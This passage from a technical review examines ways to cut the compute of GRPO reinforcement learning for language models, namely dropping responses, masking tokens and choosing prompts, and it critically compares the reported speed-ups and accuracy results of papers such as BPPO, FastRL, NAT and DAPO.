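| Longest correct, shortest incorrect | 74.5% | 493 | 3,630 s |
| Shortest correct, longest incorrect | 39.8% | 117 | 1,870 s |

The last pair shows how dangerous selection by length can be. Each update makes a short response more probable and a long one less probable, and both changes can push the model to write less. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 39.83%, about halfway between nothing and ordinary GRPO. With the two shortest responses, the penalty on the short wrong answer largely offsets this pressure, but responses still became much shorter than with random pairs. GSM8K solutions are short, so this shortening may matter more for problems that require long reasoning.

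### How selection changes the objective

In a full group, the advantages give the correct and incorrect responses equal total weight. With 12 of 16 correct, the totals are $12\times0.577=6.93$ for the correct responses and $4\times1.732=6.93$ for the incorrect ones. If the program keeps one response from each class and leaves their advantages unchanged, as BPPO does, the incorrect response has three times the weight of the correct one. In general, with $k$ of $G$ responses correct, this ratio is $k/(G-k)$, so it would be 15 with 15 of 16 correct.

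To restore the balance, each retained response has to stand for the members of its class that the program dropped. Suppose the program keeps $m_+$ of the $k$ correct responses and $m_-$ of the $G-k$ incorrect ones, and let $\tilde s_+$ and $\tilde s_-$ be the mean score gradients of those it keeps. Multiply the advantage of each retained correct response by $k/m_+$ and that of each retained incorrect response by $(G-k)/m_-$, then add up the contributions and divide by $G$:

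$$g'=\frac{k\hat A_+}{G}\,\tilde s_+ +\frac{(G-k)\hat A_-}{G}\,\tilde s_-=\sigma\,(\tilde s_+-\tilde s_-)$$

This is the GRPO update with each class mean estimated from fewer responses. If the program picks those responses at random within each class, the expected update equals the full-group update.

PODS instead recomputes the advantages from the responses it keeps. One correct and one incorrect response then have advantages of 1 and −1, which also sum to zero. But the multiplier is 0.5 for every mixed group, whatever the success rate, so PODS weights prompts differently than GRPO does.

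The table compares the three choices. The middle columns apply to a pair kept from a group with 12 of 16 correct, after averaging over the pair. The last column shows how much weight a prompt with a 5% success rate has on $\nabla p$, relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate, for random pairs from groups of 16:

| Advantages | Correct response | Incorrect response | Sum | 5% prompt relative to 50% prompt |
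|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the full group, uncorrected | 0.289 | −0.866 | −0.577 | 9.2 |
| Recomputed from the pair | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Corrected by class counts | 0.433 | −0.433 | 0 | 1.7 |

If the weights don't sum to zero, a component shared by all the score gradients no longer cancels. The measurements in *SALT* suggest that this component can be large, so the uncorrected pair's gradient may include a lot that is irrelevant. The uncorrected weights also give far more influence to prompts with very low or very high success rates. That isn't necessarily bad, since how to weight prompts by difficulty is still disputed, but it changes GRPO's objective as a side effect of the selection.

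Xu and colleagues tested one of these differences on GSM8K and found that PODS did better with advantages computed after selection than with full-group advantages. They attribute this to the advantages summing to zero over the responses in the update. Their rewards included points for format, so the numbers in the table don't apply directly, but the result suggests that the imbalance hurts performance.

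Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) correct the bias more generally in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*. Their method, DPPO, drops responses at random and divides each retained response's contribution by its *inclusion probability*, the chance of keeping it. A response with a 50% chance of being kept counts double when it is, so its average contribution doesn't change. DPPO always keeps responses whose absolute advantage is above the group's mean and drops the others with a fixed probability.

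In the example with 12 of 16 correct, the mean absolute advantage is 0.87, so the program can drop only correct responses. With a dropping probability of 0.5, it keeps about six of them at double weight and all four incorrect ones at normal weight. The classes balance on average, but not in every group. If the program keeps eight correct responses, for example, that class has a third too much weight. Correcting by class counts avoids this noise.

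Neither correction recovers the information lost by dropping responses. For a group with 12 correct and 4 incorrect responses, the variance of the difference between class means is $V(1/12+1/4)=0.33V$. For a single pair it is $2V$, six times as large. BPPO's scheduling compensates by averaging over eight times as many prompts.

Zhu and colleagues report that DPPO trained a 4-billion-parameter model on MATH 2.37 times as fast as GRPO, with average accuracy 3.36 points higher on six benchmarks. DPPO also skips whole prompts and packs sequences more tightly, so the speed-up doesn't measure the effect of dropping responses alone. The correction doesn't readily explain the higher accuracy, because there is no obvious reason why an unbiased but noisier estimate of the same gradient would train a better model.

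Reweighting by inclusion probability works only if every response has some chance of being kept, but BPPO keeps only the shortest response in each class. The gradient of the shortest correct response doesn't average to $\nabla p/p$, because it also pushes the model towards shorter responses. The correction by class counts would balance BPPO's pairs, but the model would still learn to write less. Users who want shorter responses may welcome that, but it changes the goal of training as well as the compute required.

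### Removing similar responses

Yang and colleagues found that responses with the same advantage and similar text also have similar gradients, so their method, FastRL, selects responses by their wording. It divides a group by advantage, then goes through each division in turn, keeping a response only if its Jaccard similarity to every response already kept is at most 0.2. This limit is strict, because two responses exceed it if more than a fifth of their combined distinct short token sequences appear in both. FastRL keeps at least one response at each advantage level. It also generates fewer responses in later passes over the data if it has been discarding many.

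The main runs started with groups of eight responses and trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on two sets of geometry problems. On Geometry3K, training time fell from 29.7 to 13.9 hours, while accuracy rose from 53.7% to 55.9% on its own test problems and from 51.3% to 52.6% on average over four other benchmarks. On the larger set, GeoQA8K, training was 2.13 times as fast and the average on the other benchmarks rose by 1.3 points. Most of the speed-up came from pruning, since training was still 2.06 times as fast on Geometry3K and 1.85 times as fast on GeoQA8K without the reduction in generated responses. On text, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained 2.30 times as fast on MATH and reached 73.0% accuracy instead of 72.3%.

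These are single runs, and the Geometry3K test set has only 601 problems, so a 2.2-point gain is 13 problems. The main runs also kept the mini-batch size fixed, so using fewer responses meant fewer parameter updates. This confounds the comparison in the same way as BPPO's scheduling.

A later version of FastRL removes this problem by making four updates per generation phase, the same number as GRPO. It also prunes before recomputing log-probabilities, which saves two forward passes on every dropped response. On Geometry3K, 200 steps took 8.8 hours with FastRL, 25.2 with GRPO and 18.7 with CPPO, and FastRL's peak accuracy was comparable to GRPO's. This 2.9-fold speed-up over GRPO is much larger than BPPO's 1.35-fold speed-up on the same problems, but the models and training systems differ, and FastRL also generates less.

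FastRL computes advantages over the full group and doesn't correct them after dropping responses. If seven of eight responses are correct and nearly identical, it may keep one of them with an advantage of 0.38 and the incorrect one with −2.65. It also selects non-randomly among correct responses and among incorrect ones, keeping roughly one example of each solution, whereas ordinary GRPO reinforces common solutions more often because they appear more often in the group. FastRL's selection therefore favours variety, which may be why its model solved more problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training on Geometry3K, it averaged 77.2% on this measure across the four benchmarks, compared with 74.1% for GRPO.

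### Do these rules beat random selection?

A selection rule should be judged against a random choice of the same number of responses from the same groups. Three studies give figures for such a comparison:

| Study and task | Selection rule | Random selection | Full group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, GSM8K, 8 of 16 kept | 77.7% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| *BPPO*, GSM8K, one correct and one incorrect of 16 | 76.6% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
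| Yang and colleagues, Geometry3K, average of four other benchmarks | 52.6% | 50.1% (2 of 8 kept) | 51.3% |

CPPO beat random selection by 0.7 points, or nine problems on a test of 1,319. Dropping the responses with the *largest* absolute advantages lowered accuracy to 74.2%, so advantages carry useful information. But a random half of the group did about as well as the whole group. Lin and colleagues don't report a random control for the runs that kept only one or two responses.

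The random pairs in *BPPO* always contain one correct and one incorrect response, so comparing against them tests only which correct and which incorrect response to choose. Choosing the shortest responses didn't improve accuracy over random pairs, but it cut training time by 14%, mostly through shorter responses.

Yang and colleagues give the most useful breakdown. Dropping responses at random lowered accuracy only slightly at first. It averaged 51.8% with a quarter dropped and 51.6% with half dropped, then fell to 50.1% with three-quarters dropped. Keeping one random response at each advantage level gave 52.1% and was also faster, at 2.35 times the speed of GRPO. FastRL, which adds the similarity test, averaged 52.6% at 2.14 times the speed of GRPO. Keeping every advantage level therefore accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 points between dropping three-quarters at random and FastRL. The similarity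 test accounts for the other 0.5, a difference too small to separate from chance with a single run.

Heavy random pruning does badly because the responses it keeps often all have the same reward. If four of eight responses are correct, two chosen at random have the same reward 43% of the time. Their advantages then have the same sign, so any component their gradients share does not cancel.

Xu and colleagues compared PODS with random selection of 16 responses from 64 on GSM8K. PODS's maximum-variance rule performed better throughout training. It also beat a rule that kept only the highest rewards and one that selected responses evenly across the reward range. They report these results only as curves, without values. Their slides note that random selection here is equivalent to GRPO with groups of 16 and slower generation. It therefore has as many silent groups as ordinary GRPO at that size,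 and part of PODS's advantage probably comes from keeping a rare success or failure that random selection would miss. Selecting randomly within the successes and within the failures would keep these responses too, and with 0/1 rewards it would be the same rule as PODS.

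## Can the update use only some of the tokens?

A program can keep every response and train on only part of each one, instead of dropping whole responses. Sang and colleagues do this with NAT (Not All Tokens are Needed), which picks tokens at random and corrects for the ones it leaves out. Other methods always train on the beginning of a response, or pick tokens by how uncertain the model was when it generated them. Some of these methods save computation, while others only change what the model learns.

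### Random tokens with inverse-probability weights

NAT changes nothing before the update phase, so rewards and advantages still come from whole responses. Then, for each token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, the program decides at random whether to keep it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for a kept token and 0 for a dropped one, and the inclusion probability $p_t$ is the chance that $m_t=1$. If $\ell_t$ is the token's term in the GRPO objective, ordinary GRPO averages $\ell_t$ over the response, while NAT uses

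$$\hat\mu=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{m_t}{p_t}\,\ell_t$$

DPPO weights whole responses in the same way, and statisticians call the result a Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The proof that it is unbiased takes one line, because the average of $m_t$ is $p_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbb{E}[m_t]}{p_t}\,\ell_t=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t$$

The same holds for the gradient. The program doesn't have to choose tokens independently, but, as with responses, every $p_t$ has to be above zero.

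An unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee the same training run, though. Many training programs shorten any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit. Sang and colleagues warn that lower inclusion probabilities produce longer gradients, which are shortened more often, and that this slows learning.

### Why only a prefix shortens the forward pass

The simplest version of NAT keeps each token independently with the same probability. Sang and colleagues use 0.5, so each kept token gets double weight. This saves almost no computation. To compute the probability of token 800, the model has to process all 799 tokens before it, including the dropped ones. The backward pass has to go through them too, because the gradient for token 800 flows back through the keys and values of every earlier token. The program can skip only the positions after the last kept token, and with a probability of 0.5 there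 is on average one such position.

For Qwen3-8B, Sang and colleagues measured the same peak memory with random tokens as with all tokens, and nearly the same update time (312.4 and 311.5 seconds, respectively). They nevertheless list a backward pass that needs fewer resources as an advantage of this version.

*Random prefix cutting* draws a cutoff $L$ and keeps tokens 1 to $L$. Later tokens have no influence on earlier ones, so the program can delete everything after the cutoff before the forward pass, and the remaining tokens get exactly the same probabilities as before. Both passes become shorter and store fewer activations. The inclusion probability of token $t$ is the chance that the cutoff falls at $t$ or later. If every cutoff from 1 to $T$ is equally likely, that chance is

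$$p_t=\frac{T-t+1}{T}$$

For a response of 1,000 tokens, the program keeps 500.5 tokens on average. The quadratic part of the attention cost depends on $L^2$, where $L$ is the number of tokens kept. The average of $L^2$ is about a third of $1{,}000^2$, so that part falls by about two-thirds. Token 500 has a weight of about 2. Token 900 has a 10.1% chance of inclusion and a weight of 9.9, and the last token has a 0.1% chance and a weight of 1,000.

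Sang and colleagues keep at least the first 100 tokens to avoid very short prefixes. In the same example, this raises the average number of tokens kept to 550 and attention compute to 37% of that for the full sequence, and lowers the weight of token 900 to 8.9.

Large weights make the gradient noisier. The following rough calculation isn't from Sang and colleagues. Given the text so far, the score gradient of the next token averages to zero if the program differentiates the distribution it samples from. The score gradients of different tokens in a response are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance for the whole response is the sum of the variances for its tokens. Masking multiplies token $t$'s share of that sum by about $1/p_t$. If all tokens have gradients of similar size, the average of $1/p_t$ shows how much noisier the gradient becomes:

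| What the program keeps (1,000-token responses) | Tokens in the loss | Attention cost | Variance, relative to all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token with probability 0.5 | 50% | about 100% | 2 |
| Each whole response with probability 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| A prefix with a uniform cutoff | 50% | 33% | 7.5 |
| The same, with at least 100 tokens | 55% | 37% | 6.7 |

By this estimate, dropping half of the responses adds much less noise than cutting every response at a random point. But cutting saves more attention computation and reduces the memory needed for each micro-batch. The figure of 7.5 is probably too high, because the last ten tokens account for 39% of it. Those tokens usually restate the answer, so the model gives them probabilities close to 1 and their gradients are small.

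Sang and colleagues argue that independent masking is noisier in practice because its weights are unstable, but with a constant probability of 0.5, every weight is exactly 2.

### Results over five runs

Sang and colleagues compared four methods on two models, with five runs each and the same number of updates. Besides ordinary GRPO and the two versions of NAT, they tested *fixed truncation*, which always keeps the first half of each response and uses no weights. They trained on a random 80% of the DAPO problems and sampled 16 responses to each test question at temperature 1. The table gives average accuracy with 95% confidence intervals:

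| Model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| GRPO | 76.8 ± 0.3% | 25.7 ± 1.7% | 20.2 ± 1.1% |
| Random tokens | 76.8 ± 0.6% | 24.5 ± 0.9% | 20.7 ± 1.0% |
| Random prefixes | 76.4 ± 1.0% | 23.6 ± 1.4% | 20.1 ± 1.8% |
| Fixed first half | 63.3 ± 0.4% | 19.0 ± 1.3% | 15.9 ± 1.4% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | |
| GRPO | 61.0 ± 3.1% | 25.9 ± 2.7% | 12.6 ± 2.0% |
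| Random tokens | 61.0 ± 5.0% | 19.0 ± 6.6% | 11.6 ± 5.1% |
| Random prefixes | 67.0 ± 9.3% | 17.0 ± 7.9% | 12.2 ± 1.9% |
| Fixed first half | 36.1 ± 26.5% | 3.7 ± 7.6% | 2.7 ± 7.1% |

With Qwen3-8B, both random methods came close to GRPO. Sang and colleagues don't report the accuracy before training, so we can't calculate what share of GRPO's improvement each method kept.

The intervals for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are too wide to show that the methods are equally good. Sang and colleagues treat overlapping intervals as a sign of parity, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. On AIME 2024, random prefixes scored 8.9 points below GRPO, and the combined margin of error is about 8.3 points. That drop would be significant if it were the only comparison, but it is one of several, so it could be due to chance. This model's learning rate was 20 times that of Qwen3-8B, which may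 have made all its runs less stable.

With both models, the MATH-500 intervals for random prefixes were about three times as wide as those for GRPO. Noisier gradients could cause this, although five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

### A saving that is too large

The costs for Qwen3-8B, averaged over training, were:

| Method | Peak memory | Update | Rest of the step | Whole step |
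|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.7 GB | 312 s | 317 s | 628 s |
| Random tokens | 47.8 GB | 312 s | 319 s | 632 s |
| Random prefixes | 39.2 GB | 220 s | 180 s | 401 s |
| Fixed first half | 33.8 GB | 183 s | 181 s | 365 s |

Updating on random prefixes reduced peak memory by 18% and update time by 29%. But the whole step took 36% less time, which can't happen if only the update gets faster. The rest of the step, which is mostly generation, fell from 317 to 180 seconds and accounts for 60% of the time saved. Sang and colleagues nevertheless describe generation as unchanged.

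The rest of the step may have become 43% shorter because the models learned to write fewer very long responses, since generation doesn't finish until the longest response is done. A large drop in average length doesn't fit the update times. If responses had also become 43% shorter on average, random cutting would have left less than a third of GRPO's tokens in the update. The update would then have become much more than 29% faster, unless most of its time goes to fixed overhead such as moving parameters between the CPU and the GPUs. Sang and colleagues don't compare response lengths between methods, so this explanation is a guess. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rest of the step became only 13% shorter with random prefixes.

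In the measured runs, random prefixes made training Qwen3-8B 1.57 times as fast as GRPO. If the rest of the step had stayed at 317 seconds, training would have been 1.17 times as fast, which is a safer estimate of the speedup from truncating responses alone.

### Is the first half of a response enough?

Fixed truncation lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 by 13.5 points. Sang and colleagues expected it to do badly, since it gives every token in the second half of a response an inclusion probability of zero. But *BPPO* also trains on fixed prefixes and finds almost no drop in accuracy. In its runs that applied prefixes to all the responses in a group, without selecting pairs, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH changed by −0.4 to +0.7 points across three group sizes. Qwen3-8B trained on MATH with DAPO reached 87.0% with prefixes and 87.1% without, so the choice of model doesn't explain the conflicting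 results.

| | Sang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | *BPPO*, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept | First half of each response | First $n$ tokens, where $n$ is half the *average* length |
| Training | Two passes over 80% of the DAPO problems | One pass over MATH |
| Test | 16 samples at temperature 1 | One greedy response |
| Change in accuracy on MATH problems | 76.8% to 63.3% | 87.1% to 87.0% |

If responses average 400 tokens, *BPPO* keeps only the first 200 tokens of each. A 180-token response then enters the update whole, including its final answer, while an 800-token response loses three-quarters of its text. The model therefore still gets some training on how to finish a solution, which it never gets under Sang and colleagues' rule.

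Decoding may matter just as much. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling at temperature 1 sometimes draws an unlikely one. Fixed truncation left the models with less certain predictions than GRPO did. With truncation, Qwen3-8B still solved 90.2% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, close to the 91.1% with GRPO. The model could still find the solutions but did so less reliably. This would be expected if GRPO makes a model's predictions more certain and truncation limits that effect to the first half of the response. Sampling would then draw more unlikely tokens that lead to errors in the second half, and a test with greedy decoding would miss this because it never draws them.

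Response length is a weaker explanation. With ordinary GRPO, responses in *BPPO* averaged about 260 tokens on GSM8K, 375 on MATH and 3,000 on Geometry3K. Sang and colleagues' random prefixes had a minimum of 100 tokens and covered 54% to 56% of the tokens, which gives an indirect estimate of very roughly 800 to 1,250 tokens per response. *BPPO* did find a loss on Geometry3K, where responses were longest, but it was at most one point.

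The amount of training probably doesn't explain the conflict either. A bias has more time to build up over two passes than over one, but Sang and colleagues also used half the learning rate for Qwen3-8B. Testing their truncated models with greedy decoding would be an easy way to find out how much of the conflict comes from how the models were tested.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that endings matter. When it trained Qwen3-8B-Base on only the first 20% of each response, accuracy stayed near zero and responses quickly became shorter. Training on the last 20% worked better, but still far worse than training on all tokens. The paper's checker gives the lowest reward to responses without a boxed answer, and a base model has to learn to write that box, which comes at the end. *BPPO* mostly used instruction-tuned models, which had less to learn about how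 to finish a response.

*BPPO* also varied the prefix length. Accuracy rose quickly as the prefix grew from 5% to 25% of the average response length, then levelled off. With a 50% prefix, accuracy was 75.9% on GSM8K and 45.7% on MATH, compared with 76.6% and 46.0% for whole responses. This is a mild test because these runs used BPPO's shortest pairs, and half the average length covers more than half of a shorter-than-average response.

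Prefixes saved little time. On GSM8K with groups of 16, using prefixes without selecting pairs cut training time from 12,409 to 11,398 seconds, a speed-up of 1.09. In the other GRPO settings, the speed-up was between 1.06 and 1.20. By the earlier formula, halving the update time gives a speed-up of 1.09 if the update takes about 17% of training time. Prefixes therefore can't save much more in such a system, however well the model learns from them.

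### Training on the most uncertain tokens

A random choice treats all tokens alike, although the model is far less certain about some than about others. The usual measure is the *entropy* of the model's prediction at position $t$, where $\pi_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$:

$$H_t=-\sum_v \pi_t(v)\log\pi_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in response to AIME problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which start or redirect a line of reasoning. Those with the lowest entropy mostly completed a word or a formula.

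Wang and colleagues then trained three models with DAPO, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +24% |

The largest gain was 11 points on AIME 2025 with the 32-billion-parameter model. Training on the other 80% of tokens did much worse than training on all tokens. Wang and colleagues think that uncertain tokens help the model explore different solutions. As evidence, they found that the model's predictions were more varied during training when they kept 20% of tokens than when they kept 10%, 50% or 100%. With the two larger models, keeping 10% was slightly worse than keeping 20%, and keeping all tokens was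 clearly worse.

This selection affects learning but saves almost no computation, because the uncertain tokens are spread throughout the response. The responses also became longer during training, so each step probably took more computation than before. Because the dropped tokens have no chance of being included, the selection doesn't estimate the ordinary GRPO gradient and trains the model on a different objective.

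Part of the result follows from the size of the gradients. With respect to the model's output scores, a token's score gradient has the same form as in the four-answer example, and its average squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e_{o_t}-\pi_t\|^2=1-\sum_v\pi_t(v)^2$$

where $e_{o_t}$ has a 1 in the position of the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. This is 0.5 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.002 when one of them has a probability of 99.9%. The half of the tokens with an entropy below 0.01 therefore contribute very little to the gradient whether or not the program masks them. What Wang and colleagues really tested was mostly the effect of removing the 30% in the middle.

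### Does uncertainty beat a random choice?

To show that uncertain tokens are special, they have to beat the same number of random ones. Li and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base, also using DAPO:

| Tokens in the loss | AIME | MATH | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 ± 0.9% | 71.8 ± 1.3% | 34.4 ± 0.5% |
| Random 20% | 8.1 ± 1.0% | 70.9 ± 1.1% | 33.7 ± 0.7% |
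| 20% with the highest entropy | 1.8 ± 1.3% | 74.4 ± 1.0% | 34.4 ± 1.1% |

Updating on a random fifth of the tokens worked nearly as well as updating on all of them. Using the most uncertain fifth worked slightly better on average than using a random fifth, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

This agrees with the small average gain that Wang and colleagues found at 8 billion parameters, but the results on hard problems differ. Training on uncertain tokens helped a little on AIME in Wang and colleagues' run and hurt in Li and colleagues' run. Li and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens instead of 20,480, and their AIME scores were low throughout, so this isn't a clean replication. They also didn't repeat the comparison at 14 or 32 billion parameters, where Wang and colleagues found their main gains. The most important open question about the method is whether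 a random fifth of the tokens would do as well in those larger models.

By the earlier estimate, keeping a random fifth of the tokens makes the gradient about five times as noisy, just as keeping a fifth of the responses would. The success of random tokens therefore suggests that these runs could tolerate much more noise, and doesn't mean that the other 80% duplicate them. If the runs can tolerate that noise, dropping whole responses would also work and would actually save computation.

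Li and colleagues also tried a different signal, the entropy of attention, which is low when a token draws on a few earlier positions and high when it draws on many. Training on only the 20% of tokens with the most widely spread attention collapsed in five of eight runs. Their best average, 37.4%, came from keeping every token but giving the most weight to those with concentrated attention early in training and to those with widely spread attention later. This improved learning but did not reduce computation.

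### Should large gradients count for more or less?

The tokens with the largest gradients aren't necessarily the best ones to learn from. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that a token's gradient with respect to the model's internal activations lies between two multiples of $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave that token. The proof assumes that no layer stretches or shrinks gradients beyond fixed limits. A token with probability 0.1 can therefore have a gradient about nine times as large as one with probability 0.9.

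In tests on logic puzzles with a 7-billion-parameter model, updating only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of likely tokens more than updating on the likely tokens themselves. After an ordinary update, slightly less than half of the likely tokens with positive advantages had become more probable, although the update was supposed to raise them all.

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. One multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, so unlikely tokens count for less. With $\alpha=0.3$, a token with probability 0.1 keeps 73% of its advantage and one with probability 0.9 keeps 97%. The other, called Lopti, updates on the unlikely tokens first and then on the likely ones. On the puzzles, the two methods improved the performance of a 3-billion-parameter model by 35.9% and 38.5% relative to GRPO. On mathematics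 with a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Reweighting adds almost no computation, but Lopti adds more because it updates twice.

Removing the likely tokens altogether clearly hurt GRPO on the puzzles. This can be consistent with the success of training on only high-entropy tokens, because the two rules select tokens differently. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A rule based on entropy treats the position the same way whichever token the model draws, so the score gradients it keeps still average to zero. A rule that keeps only tokens with probabilities below 0.5 keeps this position only when the model draws the less likely token. The score gradients it keeps therefore push towards unlikely tokens, and this push cancels only to the extent that positive and negative advantages balance.

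Later work hasn't settled on a rule for choosing tokens. *GMTS* (2026) drops the tokens with the smallest gradients, so it relies most on the tokens whose influence Yang and colleagues try to reduce. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) criticises methods that depend on a single signal such as entropy or gradient size, and combines the model's uncertainty with the probability of the sampled token. Like entropy masks, both rules can pick tokens anywhere in a response, so they save little computation.

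### Training on very few tokens

In *Token-Efficient RL for LLM Reasoning*, Lee and Tong (2025) report the largest gains from dropping tokens. They trained Qwen2-1.5B with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to some of its layers. Their first method, S-GRPO, always keeps the first $\alpha$ tokens of a response, then adds later ones at random until it has $k$. It doesn't correct for the tokens' unequal chances of being kept.

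Their other method, T-SPMO, gives each token its own advantage. This is the average reward of the responses that continue a shared beginning with that token, minus the average reward of all the responses that share the beginning. If 20 responses share a beginning and have an average reward of 0.4, and the five that continue with "multiply" have an average of 0.8, that token's advantage is 0.4. Once a response has diverged from all the others, both averages are the same and the advantage is zero. The model therefore learns only from the points where responses branch, most of which are near the beginning. To reach later tokens, the method restarts generation from the middle of earlier responses.

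| Method | Tokens in the loss per problem (word problems) | Word problems | Three-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45.0% | 3.9% |
| GRPO, all tokens | 1,205 | 46.7% | 4.4% |
| S-GRPO | 558 | 70.3% | 22.9% |
| T-SPMO | 21 | 71.6% | 70.0% |

Lee and Tong suggest that using fewer tokens prevents overfitting when only a few parameters can change. This is hard to accept because the GRPO baseline's responses averaged about 150 tokens on the word problems, and a version of S-GRPO that could use up to 100 tokens per response reached 66.0%. Using the remaining tokens as well is unlikely to have eliminated nearly all of the improvement. The GRPO baseline more likely learned almost nothing because its settings were unsuitable, especially since Lee and Tong tuned the number of steps for S-GRPO and then used it for GRPO. The best S-GRPO setting on the word problems used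 a fixed prefix of exactly the first 100 tokens.

T-SPMO's success on multiplication is more convincing because it also did far better than S-GRPO. But although T-SPMO uses fewer tokens in the loss, it generated many more, with 50 responses per prompt instead of 8. With groups of 8, its accuracy on multiplication was only 11.1%.

*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) computes the update from only the first token of each response. This token selects either long reasoning or a short answer, and the program discards all later tokens before the update, so the memory for activations no longer grows with the length of the response. This works because the model only has to learn when to reason at length. Learning to reason better would require gradients from the reasoning itself.

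## Can the generation budget be spent on more useful responses?

Dropping responses or tokens from the update doesn't reduce the compute used to generate them. Saving that compute requires choosing more carefully which responses the model writes, or getting more use out of what it has already written.

### Replacing silent groups

Dynamic sampling in *DAPO* fills every update with mixed groups by discarding silent groups and drawing new prompts until the batch is full. If a share $s$ of groups is silent, this requires generating $1/(1-s)$ times as many groups. At the 43% estimated from the Big-Math responses for groups of eight, that is 1.75 times as many.

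Adding dynamic sampling as the last component of the *DAPO* recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%. The paper reports that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps and generation time depends mostly on the longest responses. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured generation time per step with a 7-billion-parameter model. DAPO generated three times as many responses per step as GRPO (12,288 instead of 4,096), and generation took twice as long (about 500 seconds instead of 250).

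*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for discarding hard prompts and biasing training towards medium difficulty, but ordinary GRPO has the same bias. A silent group adds nothing to GRPO's update, so replacing it with a group from a randomly drawn prompt doesn't change the prompts' relative weights in the average update. Dynamic sampling makes the update larger and less noisy, much as a larger prompt batch would. The ablation in *DAPO* doesn't include GRPO with a larger batch, so it doesn't show whether discarding silent groups has any further benefit.

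*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling used more compute and, after about 75 steps, gave lower accuracy than training without it. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to filtering, which may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only bad ones. That can't happen in the original DAPO method, which keeps or removes whole groups of responses, so the experiment may have used a different method.

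### Skipping prompts before generation

GRESO (2025) is designed to avoid generating silent groups. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRESO skips a prompt with a probability that depends on how many of the prompt's latest groups in a row were silent. Because the skipping is random, GRESO still returns to the prompt occasionally and can detect whether the model has improved.

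The prediction can be wrong. With groups of eight, a prompt with a 5% success rate has a 29% chance of producing three groups in a row with no correct responses, but its next group still has a 34% chance of being mixed. *ThinkPrior* (2026) also points out that the program must generate responses to build up a history before it can use one. In a run that makes only one or two passes over its prompts, GRESO has little history to use.

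Two other methods learn to predict which prompts will be useful, and neither generates responses beyond those needed for training. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small separate model for the predictions. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) updates its predictions during training and removed 55% to 96% of silent groups. It increased the accuracy gain from training by about 32% on a mathematics task and 28% on a coding task. The mathematics comparison is fairer than most because the paper tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Selecting prompts once, before training, achieved half to two-thirds of the method's gain.

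Skipping prompts changes the objective in a way that dynamic sampling doesn't. Sampling a prompt half as often halves its average weight, because this skips groups with mixed rewards as well as groups that give no gradient. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also notes that the choice of sampler changes the objective.

A program can also stop generating a group of responses partway through. *Selective Rollout* (2026) does this when training agents that act over many steps, if a group's responses are too similar so far. This avoids completing groups that were likely to end with identical rewards.

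### Dividing the budget by predicted variance

VIP, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, sets how many responses to generate for each prompt in a batch. It predicts each prompt's success rate, calculates how much noise the prompt will add to the update, and divides a fixed budget among the prompts to minimise the total noise.

To predict each prompt's probability of success $p$, VIP first uses a small text model to convert every prompt into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar prompts have similar lists. It then models the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar inputs have similar values. Every prompt starts with a predicted probability of 50%. After each step, VIP sets the log-odds of the sampled prompts to their observed values and adjusts those of the other prompts according to their similarity to the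 sampled ones.

Suppose the program samples eight responses to one prompt and six are correct. That prompt's log-odds rise from 0 to 1.10. The log-odds of another prompt, whose similarity to the first is 0.8, rise by $0.8\times1.10=0.88$, which raises its predicted success rate from 50% to 71%.

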